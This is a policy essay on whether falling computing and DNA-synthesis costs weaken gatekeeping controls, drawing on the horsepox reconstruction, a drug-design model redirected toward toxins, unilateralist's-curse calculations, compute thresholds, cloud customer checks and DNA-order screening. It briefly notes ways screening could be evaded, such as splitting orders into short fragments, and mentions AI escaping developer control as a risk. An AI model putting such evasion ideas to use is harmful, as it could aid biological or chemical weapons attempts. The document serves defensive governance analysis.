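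After losing the argument over research, NSA kept some influence over the national standards that most companies follow, which affected people who would never have asked it for a grant. It had already persuaded IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard from 64 bits to 56, after asking for 48. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) recounts that the agency helped secure private communications from the mid-1990s, but in the 2000s also promoted an algorithm that it could break. People may stop trusting safety advice from an agency that has a secret interest in the weaknesses.

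### DNA synthesis and the horsepox virus

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Around 2000, a gene-length piece cost roughly $10 per base, the basic unit of DNA, and by 2017 large suppliers charged about ten cents. The price fell a hundredfold in 17 years, or about 1.3× a year, which is slower than the central estimates for AI in the previous section. It still fell enough for a small company to afford an unusual project.

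The project reconstructed horsepox, a virus that may no longer exist in nature. Horsepox doesn't infect people but belongs to the same family as smallpox, which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared eradicated in 1980. David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta in Canada rebuilt the virus from purchased DNA, reportedly for about $100,000. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work and announced it in March 2017. *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (Noyce, Lederman and Evans, 2018) explains that the researchers wanted a safer smallpox vaccine and couldn't get access to the only known specimen of horsepox. Lederman is Tonix's chief executive.

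Critics questioned whether the vaccine was worth the risk. Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that publishing the work made smallpox technically easier to recreate and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* argues that the case for the vaccine depends on a series of assumptions, including that an ancestor of today's vaccine virus would not cause the same side effects.

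No public funder had to approve the project, because Tonix was paying. American rules on dual-use research at the time applied to institutions with federal funding and to a short list of agents that didn't include horsepox. Evans said he had cleared the work with his university and consulted Canadian federal regulators, so people who could have objected did know about it. After he described it to a WHO advisory committee in November 2016, the committee noted that the authorities may not have fully understood how significant the work was or whether it needed their approval. The authorities seem to have treated it as work on a minor animal virus, and their job didn't usually include deciding whether anyone should demonstrate how to rebuild a relative of smallpox.

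*Science* and *Nature Communications* turned the paper down. An editor at *Science* told Evans that it didn't offer enough new biology to justify the administrative burden of a dual-use review. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. As with the three ethics boards in an earlier section, the researchers needed only one approval. Even if all three journals had refused, the central fact would have been public, because Tonix had announced the result ten months earlier.

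Funding conditions failed first, because they didn't cover the work, and the reviewers and journals that saw it disagreed about how dangerous it was. Nobody is known to have used the paper to make smallpox. That is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because very few people would want to try and a single success could be catastrophic.

The main response was to look for a control at the point of sale. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the paper led both the federal government and the synthesis industry to consider how to strengthen the screening of DNA orders. Screening can cover customers who have no grant, but strengthening it has been slow. In December 2025 a physician at Johns Hopkins University was still asking Congress for a law on gene synthesis (Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). The July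 2026 US policy still doesn't cover private companies that receive no federal money.

### A drug-design model turned to poisons

The earlier example of a chemist whose drug-screening model searches for poisons is based on a real case in which computing was the only cost. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to design drugs and predict which would be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the company's researchers set the software to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it.

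Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that in less than six hours, on the company's own server, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right.

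Nobody outside the company had to approve the exercise. It involved no human subjects, organisms or controlled chemicals, and it used too little computing for a supplier to notice anything unusual. The researchers wrote that they had worked in the field for decades without seriously considering this kind of misuse, so a review board that relied on them to report the danger would probably never have heard of it.

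"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) reported the general result but withheld the molecules and the altered software. This was sensible, though it could only slow an imitator, because similar software and toxicity data were already public. The paper recommended that developers control access to their models, that universities teach students about misuse, and that companies have a way to alert the authorities. It became a standard example in debates about AI and weapons, but it doesn't seem to have led to any binding rule on such software.

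### How far the comparison with AI goes

Biological and chemical weapons still need materials and laboratory skill. Evans ran a laboratory that specialised in poxviruses, and a customer without such a laboratory could have bought the same DNA and still been unable to make the virus. This barrier is getting lower. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* judges that many molecular biologists could now carry out the horsepox work, and Pannu told Congress that robotic equipment is reducing the expertise and labour each step requires. She also said that some language models outperform expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge, although AI models designed for biology still had significant limitations. An AI system that breaks into computer networks needs no comparable physical work, so falling costs could make cyberattacks easier well before biological ones.

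The good outcome in cryptography is also a poor guide to dangerous AI research because encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Its spread made the NSA's work harder, but encrypting an email does no direct harm to anyone else. The controls therefore left people much less secure, and relaxing them brought large benefits. A model that designs poisons offers the public no such protection. Defenders in cryptography also had an unusual mathematical advantage, since adding a few bits to a key could cancel years of progress in computing. Models that find software flaws help defenders as well as attackers, but no one has found a similarly easy adjustment that keeps defenders permanently ahead.

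AI models resemble encryption software most closely in how easily they spread. The National Research Council observed in 1996 that a single copy of an encryption program taken abroad could be copied without limit. The same is true of an open-weight model. A DNA sequence is just as easy to copy, but most people who want the physical DNA must order it, and the supplier can refuse each order. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on her own computer without further permission.

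Large AI models differ from encryption software in the cost of making the first copy. Zimmermann wrote his program largely by himself, whereas only a few companies can pay for the largest AI training runs. For a while, then, a government knows whom to regulate, an advantage it did not have with Zimmermann. For any given model, that advantage ends when the developer releases the parameters, someone steals them, or training an equivalent becomes cheap enough for everyone else.

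## Does cheap computing defeat these controls? The argument premise by premise

In cryptography and DNA synthesis, gatekeeping controls lost much of their force once small groups could pay for the work themselves. The argument that the same will happen in AI has four premises:

1. Gatekeeping controls bind only people who need what the gatekeeper can withhold.
2. As computing gets cheaper, more people can do dangerous AI research without a grant, an employer or a journal.
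3. Some of these people will go ahead.
4. One of them may be enough to cause serious harm.

The conclusion is that gatekeeping will protect us less and less, though it would still stop some projects. Two people could accept all four premises and still disagree about how much protection would be lost.

### How quickly the protection shrinks

The numbers in this example are inventions, not estimates. Suppose that researchers start 100 dangerous projects a year, and that a review board has a coverage of 0.9, a detection rate of 0.7 and an enforcement rate of 0.9. By the first section's formula, the share it stops is

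0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 57%.

If coverage falls to 0.3, the share falls to

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 19%.

Coverage can fall this far even if everyone who used to apply to the board still does. Suppose cheaper computing makes 200 more dangerous projects possible each year, none of which needs approval. The board still reviews 90 projects and stops about 57, so its members would notice no change in their work. But about 243 dangerous projects now go ahead each year instead of 43.

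If a single project could cause a catastrophe, we also need the chance that at least one goes ahead. When each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of proceeding, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People able to do the work | Chance that at least one proceeds if p = 1% | Chance if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 99% |

Halving *p* for 100 people still leaves a 39 per cent chance. A government would have to cut *p* to about a tenth of its original value to return to the 10 per cent risk that ten people posed.

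We can also combine the two calculations. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of trying to start a dangerous project, and 90 of them need approval from the board in the example. The chance that at least one project goes ahead is about 35 per cent. If another 200 people gain the means to do the work without approval, the chance rises to 91 per cent.

### Can researchers do without a gatekeeper?

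Someone who can afford the chips may still need colleagues, a good reputation, data or a laboratory. Pilz and colleagues observe that the largest developers' new techniques now spread mainly when employees change companies, and that high-quality data matter a great deal in many specialised fields. A chemist who can pay for a training run may therefore still lack the measurements to train on. Reputation can matter too. Connor Leahy had free computing and no employer to stop him from releasing his copy of GPT-2, but he kept it private after other researchers talked to him.

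These pressures have some effect, but they are unreliable. People knew to call Leahy because he had announced his plan. A colleague may help with one piece of code without knowing what it is for, and nobody is responsible for asking. Reputation mostly restrains people who want credit for their work, many of whom would have accepted a review board anyway. Anyone who only wants to fine-tune a public model can often use free data and published instructions. A laboratory is harder to do without, but only some dangerous projects need one.

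In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a broader reason for optimism. He argues that societies often get good results without relying on each person to judge well. He imagines a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because the later stages of drug development are there to catch such problems.

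But she has to go through those later stages only because she wants to sell a medicine. Someone who uses similar software to look for poisons never has to apply for a licence. Armstrong himself makes exceptions for tail risks (unlikely but extreme disasters), areas with little regulation and new technologies. He thinks future AI falls under all three.

Armstrong also thinks small companies have less need to worry than large ones, because governments can more easily regulate their products after a problem appears. This is reasonable for products people buy from the company, but not for an open-weight model, which is just as hard to recall whether a large company or a student released it.

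### Do new capabilities stay with large developers?

Because a few large companies usually reach new capabilities first, a government might be able to keep control of the most advanced AI even while less advanced AI spreads.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes controls on absolute capability from controls on relative capability. The first kind covers every model above a fixed level, such as any model that can break into a bank's network. The second covers the most capable models at any given time, such as those of the ten leading developers.

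A rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute covers more people every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count, made four years after GPT-3, which found that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule set at GPT-3's level would eventually cover individual citizens, which they think would be impractical and undesirable. A rule for only the ten leading developers would not cover more developers over time. They think such controls may remain more feasible, but only alongside measures that help society cope with the models the controls don't cover.

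Relative control works best when the danger depends on a model being ahead of others. If a model becomes capable enough to evade its developer's control, this will probably happen first at a company with one of the most advanced models. Relative control works badly when the danger stays the same however far others have advanced. A poison is just as deadly if the model that designed it is ten years out of date. Cyberattacks fall in between, because an old model may find only flaws that newer models have already helped to repair.

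Relative control also makes less sense once a skill stops improving. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. The richest company can't do this noticeably better than a student. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, smaller developers will catch up and the leaders will have no better model to defend with. They could still run many more copies of an equally good model, which might help protect computer networks but would do little against a poison with no antidote.

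Theft and leaks can end a lead much sooner. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and within a week somebody had put it online. A leading company that moves staff from capability to safety work may also let less careful competitors catch up. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause would probably work only while few developers have the dangerous capability, and a long pause gives more developers time to reach it.

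California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't fit neatly into either category because it measures compute rather than capability. As chips get cheaper, more developers will be able to afford a run of that size, so the law could cover more companies. But better algorithms will also let developers build increasingly capable models with less compute, so the law could miss a growing number of dangerous models.

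### Will somebody go ahead?

Good intentions don't always prevent harm, so the chance that a given researcher will proceed could be as high as 1 per cent even though most AI researchers don't want to hurt anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They describe the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people could each take some action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, and each estimates this separately. Some will be too optimistic, and because it takes only one person to act, the highest estimate decides the outcome even if the average estimate is accurate.

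They give a historical example from Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person observes *V* plus a random error, and acts if the total is positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x, the chance that one person wrongly acts is

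p = 1 − F(−V).

The chance that at least one of *n* people wrongly acts is still 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1, then *p* is about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five.

On the same assumptions, a majority of five people would wrongly approve the action only about 3 per cent of the time. This is a good argument for review boards, which replace the judgement of the most optimistic researcher with that of a group. But a board can restrain only people who submit their projects and accept its decision.

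People can also correct for the curse on their own. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is often whoever overestimated its value most. Similarly, a researcher who knows that others could do the same dangerous work can ask why none of them has. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that instead of acting whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. To use this rule, a researcher needs a rough idea of how many others could act, and that number becomes harder to estimate as computing gets cheaper.

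None of this helps with people who intend harm, because they aren't trying to estimate the common good. They are probably much rarer than well-meaning people who misjudge a risk, but both groups will grow as the number of capable people grows.

### Do people decide independently?

The formula assumes that each person decides independently. But AI researchers read many of the same papers, use the same models and hear the same warnings, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If everyone always decided the same way, 100 people would be no more likely to produce a dangerous project than one person.

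For a milder case, suppose a dangerous idea has an even chance of becoming fashionable. If it does, each of 100 people has a 2 per cent chance of pursuing it, and if it doesn't, nobody will. Each person's average chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one person pursues the idea falls from 63 per cent to 43 per cent. But if one person does pursue it, we should expect others to as well.

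Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the economist James Miller's concern that developers will take more risks as their number grows, because each thinks somebody else will take the risk if it doesn't. In that case *p* rises with *n*, and the danger grows faster than in the table.

Newcomers may also differ from the people who could already do the work. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, which would leave those with the means more enthusiastic than average. This applies well to specialised equipment but less well to AI, since many people rent chips or download models for ordinary reasons. Most of them will have no interest in a dangerous project, so the average *p* could fall as *n* rises.

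Nobody has measured *p* for dangerous AI research, and these effects work in different directions, so the table can't predict when a dangerous project will happen. It does show that the number of capable people can matter a great deal even if almost all of them are careful.

### Has acting alone usually been a good thing?

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people become less willing to act alone, for example by deferring to a law or a vote. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that the historical record doesn't support this advice. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this, agreeing that it's unclear whether more conformity would have made the past better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access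 to them presumably opposed doing so.

They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. Earlier scholars may also have deferred too much to authority, which would have made a bias towards acting alone a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so the same bias may do more harm today.

Their reply seems right for dangerous research, though it doesn't settle how much conformity we should want in general. Most past dissenters could do only limited damage if they were wrong, so their long record of benefits is little guide to projects whose worst outcome is a pandemic.

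### Are cheap projects mostly repeats?

The large developers' head start may give somebody time to build a defence before a student can afford the same capability. For example, training a model that finds only flaws that software companies have already fixed does little harm. Many cheap projects might therefore not count as dangerous, which would make *n* considerably smaller.

This depends on the leaders having looked for the danger and on others having acted in time. A hospital that never installed the update is still vulnerable to an old attack. Small developers also do more than copy the leaders. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups that gain access to a capability to explore a wider range of uses, because their interests are broader than those of companies. Most of these new uses will be harmless or valuable, but the drug-design company's search for poisons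 was also a new use of fairly ordinary software. Defences against the known dangers of an old capability may not cover a use that nobody has tried.

### Is one project enough?

Somebody usually has to use a dangerous model before it causes harm, and that person can fail. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion (the model becomes available to users), use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs if an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's systems. If the company makes weapons, the impact might come later, when a hostile state buys files the criminal stole and uses them to copy a weapon or find its weaknesses. The criminal fails if the staff recognise that the emails are deceptive, and the later damage is much smaller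 if he can't find a buyer.

Suppose only one in ten people who go ahead gets through these later stages. With 100 people and a *p* of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one serious harm falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. With 1,000 people, it returns to 63 per cent. So a barrier that stops nine in ten attempts can offset a tenfold increase in the number of capable people, but not a larger one.

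This barrier is higher for a new virus, which somebody has to make in a laboratory, than for a cyberattack. If a system escapes its developer's control, there may be no human user whose mistakes could stop it.

Whether one project is enough also depends on how the harm adds up. If ten times as many criminals use AI for fraud, they may do roughly ten times as much damage. A control that stops 19 per cent of them is then still worth having, and one more fraudster makes little difference. With an engineered pandemic, one success could outweigh all the attempts the control prevented. People can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same fall in coverage, depending on whether they think mainly about fraud or pandemics.

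### The developers who never needed a grant

Cheap computing explains only part of why gatekeeping misses dangerous AI research. The richest developers never needed public grants or journals, so public funders and journals would have little control over them even if computing had stayed expensive.

Gatekeeping works best on researchers, typically academics, who need a grant to do the work and a publication to advance their careers. The largest developers are outside the system because they can pay for their own research. As costs fall, small developers also leave it because they no longer need much money, and more academics can manage without a grant.

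The largest developers are few and easy to find, and Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing them could address the most severe risks, at least for a time. These developers also depend on investors, chip suppliers and skilled staff, any of whom could in principle refuse to cooperate with a dangerous project. Developers depend more on investors as the most advanced models become more expensive, but investors usually want the model finished. Small developers are harder to find and don't need investors.

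### Does review hand the lead to those who skip it?

If controls mainly restrain careful researchers, they might let less careful ones get ahead. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that regulating AI research would strengthen the world's worst governments. Military power depends heavily on computing, so a country that holds back its researchers risks falling behind one that doesn't. He also thought that stopping individuals from doing the research would be very difficult in any country.

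McGinnis wanted the US government to fund "friendly AI" instead, roughly meaning AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom. The money would give researchers in the most technologically advanced country a reason to work on safe designs. Friendly AI might then help prevent people from building less friendly kinds, and could warn governments about the dangers of other new technologies.

Only his point about individuals depends on cheap computing. Rival governments can afford expensive research, so they would be a problem even if computing costs stopped falling. His alternative has the same limit as a funding condition, since a grant can attract researchers to safe work but can't restrain someone who doesn't want the money. Its advantage over a restriction is that if publicly funded researchers find a better way to make models safe, small developers can adopt it as cheaply as other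 published methods. This helps with people who would rather build something safe, but not with those who don't care.

Too many approvals can make the imbalance worse. Bostrom and colleagues describe the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one person can block a project that needs everyone's agreement. If a worthwhile project needs approval from all five reviewers, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it, the project has a 41 per cent chance of being blocked. A government that responded to cheap computing by adding reviewers would mainly burden the researchers who still apply.

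Legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the idea that a country becomes safer by removing safeguards to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that gives up its safeguards to gain a lead may therefore not keep it for long. But supporters of deregulation could cite the same figure, since a country with a small lead can lose it through a short delay.

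The length of the delay therefore matters. China's ethics committees normally have 30 days to decide on an AI project, while the US policy on pathogens allows 90 days for independent review. If a competitor is three months behind, a 90-day wait could use up the lead. A 30-day review that takes place while engineers prepare the training run might add almost no delay. The claim that review lets competitors catch up is much stronger against slow or unpredictable review than against review in general.

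Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who doubted that anyone could say clearly what counts as AGI, prefers openness to regulation. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubt that anyone can guarantee a friendly AGI, but they think there are options besides holding development back and rushing ahead recklessly. They look for ways to improve the odds, especially in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and change.

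Sotala and Yampolskiy thought governments might not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to the public and policymakers. Human-level AGI might then arrive before countries could finish negotiating a treaty. Goertzel has since argued that open and decentralised development is the best way to avoid a catastrophe. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he favours an approach like that of Hyperon, an open-source AGI project he leads, so he has a stake in that conclusion.

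Openness is a better response to the richest developers than to the spread of cheap capabilities. If outsiders can inspect the most advanced models, a few companies can't as easily hide the models' dangers or keep the benefits for themselves. But publishing a model also gives its capabilities to everyone who can download and run it, which increases *n* immediately instead of over several years. Goertzel's approach therefore works only if open models help defenders more than attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests they will in some fields but not others.

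## Measures that could supplement funding and review

A student can fine-tune a downloaded model for $8 without a grant, a review board's approval or a journal's acceptance. She still needs chips, and she may need DNA or chemicals to act on the model's output. She is also subject to her country's laws, and other people can prepare for what she might do. Governments can therefore use supply controls, laws and preparedness to reduce the risk from people whom funders and boards don't reach, though cheap computing weakens some of these measures much more than others.

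### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold places legal duties on the developer of any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. The main one in force is in the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. At the rental price given in the first section, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million.

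Duties triggered by compute thresholds apply whoever pays for the training, so they reach rich developers that no public funder could influence. A developer can also calculate the size of a run before starting it, but can't test what a model can do until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds partly because they are objective and allow governments to act early. A US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists it as revoked, which leaves state laws such as California's.

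A fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a government sets its threshold there. Within a year, another developer could train an equally dangerous model using well under 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how far the government would have to lower the threshold to keep catching such models, at the four rates of progress used in the earlier section on costs.

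| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold needed after one year | After three years | Cost of a run at the three-year threshold, at constant chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² | $34,000 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | $640 |

The bottom rows are speculative, since nobody knows whether such fast progress could last three years, and small training runs may benefit less from it than large ones. But even at the slowest rate, the cost of a run that the government needs to catch falls from $140 million to $5 million.

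Developers can also get a more capable model without a large training run. *Beyond Training* lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller finished model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Neither the EU threshold nor the old American one counts the computing a model uses when it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who thinks thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

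Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and the European Commission can do this without a full vote in Parliament, but a lower threshold covers many more developers, most of them harmless. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and only two had used more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have passed the lower figure (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 the higher one (45 to 148). Regulators could probably cope with 165 models. If they lowered the threshold to the table's figure of 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, they would have to supervise every developer who spent $34,000 on training a model.

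A threshold in dollars becomes outdated even faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed state bill that set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. If algorithms improve 6× a year and chips 1.5×, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 9 each year.

Thresholds are therefore much better at identifying the largest developers than at catching everyone with a particular dangerous capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as a first filter to pick out models that need closer testing. This seems like the right use of a threshold, as long as governments don't treat models below it as safe.

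### Customer checks by cloud providers

Most people who can't afford a data centre rent chips from a cloud provider, which could check who they are and what they plan to do before serving them. Banks already do similar "know your customer" checks to prevent money laundering. A provider can notice a large training run without reading the customer's data, because it can see how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It can also cut the customer off immediately, which a review board can't do.

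These checks would reach a self-funded start-up or a researcher with no university affiliation. They work well for large runs. At the speed assumed in the first section, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month, which no provider could overlook. But if the compute needed for the same capability fell 6× a year, after three years a run with that capability would take about 460 chips for a month, and many ordinary businesses rent that many. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few chip-hours and would look like any other small job.

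A customer could also split a run among several providers so that none saw all of it, or avoid them altogether by buying chips. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent instead. They could also require new chips to report their location in order to function. This would restore some of the dependence that gatekeeping relies on, with cloud providers as the gatekeepers. It would also give a lot of power to a few companies, some of which build AI models themselves, and a start-up might reasonably object to describing its plans to a competitor.

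In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. The rule was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Providers still mostly decide for themselves what to ask domestic customers.

### Tiered access to public computing

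Governments also supply computing, and can ask more of researchers who want a lot of it. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed tiers for the US resource, which was then still being planned.

A student who wanted a small allocation would describe her project and sign a code of conduct, and staff would occasionally check that she was using the chips as described. A team that wanted to train a large general-purpose model would go through a longer review and agree on how it would publish and share the model. It might also have to pay for an outside audit or let a few dozen researchers look for flaws for a reward.

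Making access to computing conditional on review mainly reaches academics whose grants pay for salaries but not for large amounts of computing. It has the same weakness as a funding condition, because anyone who can rent chips elsewhere can avoid the review, and more researchers will be able to do so as prices fall.

Setting the tiers is also difficult. Heim and Anderljung suggested starting from a fraction of the compute used to train the best current models. Training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, so the boundary for extra review would rise just as quickly, even though a model that designs poisons is no safer when other models grow larger. Heim and Anderljung recognised part of this problem and recommended different boundaries for different fields, because protein-folding models need far less compute than language models.

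Their other idea, which may stay useful for longer, is for the public resource to host models on its own computers and let researchers study them through an online service that monitors requests for misuse. Academics could then share a risky model with one another without publishing its parameters. The service would appeal even to researchers who could pay for their own chips, since running a large model is a lot of work. Neither tiered safety review nor monitored sharing is yet a standard part of access to the American pilot described earlier.

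### Screening DNA orders

Even if an AI model designs a virus, someone still has to turn the design into physical DNA, and most people order it from a supplier. The supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse the order. Screening therefore gives a second chance to stop dangerous projects that begin on a computer, which the July 2026 US policy on pathogen research mostly doesn't cover.

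The US first made screening of DNA synthesis orders a funding condition. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the government's health-emergency agency, describes the framework the White House released in April 2024. It required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. In May 2025, President Trump directed officials by executive order to revise or replace the framework. They issued its successor on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

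A virologist with a federal grant who orders a gene under the new policy must use a certified supplier. The supplier must check her identity and send any order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. If the software flags the sequence, the supplier and the operator of the software report the order to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years. If the virologist buys a benchtop machine instead, it must print only sequences that verified software has authorised, except during limited offline use. If she breaks the rules, she and her university face much the same penalties as under the July 2026 policy.

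The biggest improvement is in detection. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, whereas NIST will now set standards and check screening software against them. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, much as GAO's investigators did with their invented surgical gel. This work depends on funding, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubting whether the money will arrive. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

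Coverage has hardly changed, because the policy still binds only people who take federal money. A private company like the one that paid for the horsepox work could order from a supplier that screens nobody. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen them all, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and may even gain business by skipping it. Gammack makes this complaint on behalf of the DNA suppliers that already screen in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Those suppliers bear the costs and delays of screening, and less careful competitors can win the orders they turn down.

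Someone could also try to get around the software. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that a terrorist might order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), by staff at the nonprofit biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, says that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. It also says that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes.

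Screening software can improve too. Researchers found in 2025 that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade it, and screening companies shipped fixes before the study was published. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* sensibly concludes that somebody has to keep paying for such updates and checking that suppliers install them.

Cheap computing doesn't remove the need for DNA, so it weakens this control less than it weakens a compute threshold. Cheaper DNA synthesis is a bigger threat to the control, because more laboratories may start making their own DNA. The new policy covers new synthesis machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in use, and that the government only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back. She adds that the policy applies only in the US, and that laboratories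 can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applied only to the suppliers that screened, a dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 72 per cent chance of being recognised (0.8 × 0.9). But a terrorist wouldn't choose at random, so Sentinel Bio also wants to make it hard to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

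Congress could require gene synthesis providers to screen all orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, which would have the Commerce Department impose this requirement. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and California has considered a state version. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. Congress hasn't passed either bill, and NTI now hopes for a combined law early in the new Congress that begins in January 2027.

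Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a US law might also lead foreign suppliers to start screening so they can keep selling to American customers, with no need for a treaty. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

### Licensing and liability

Licensing makes an activity illegal without permission, whoever pays for it. The Federal Select Agent Program already works this way for listed pathogens. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability. Such an agency could inspect a developer, attach conditions to its licence and withdraw the licence, even if the developer had never wanted a grant or a publication.

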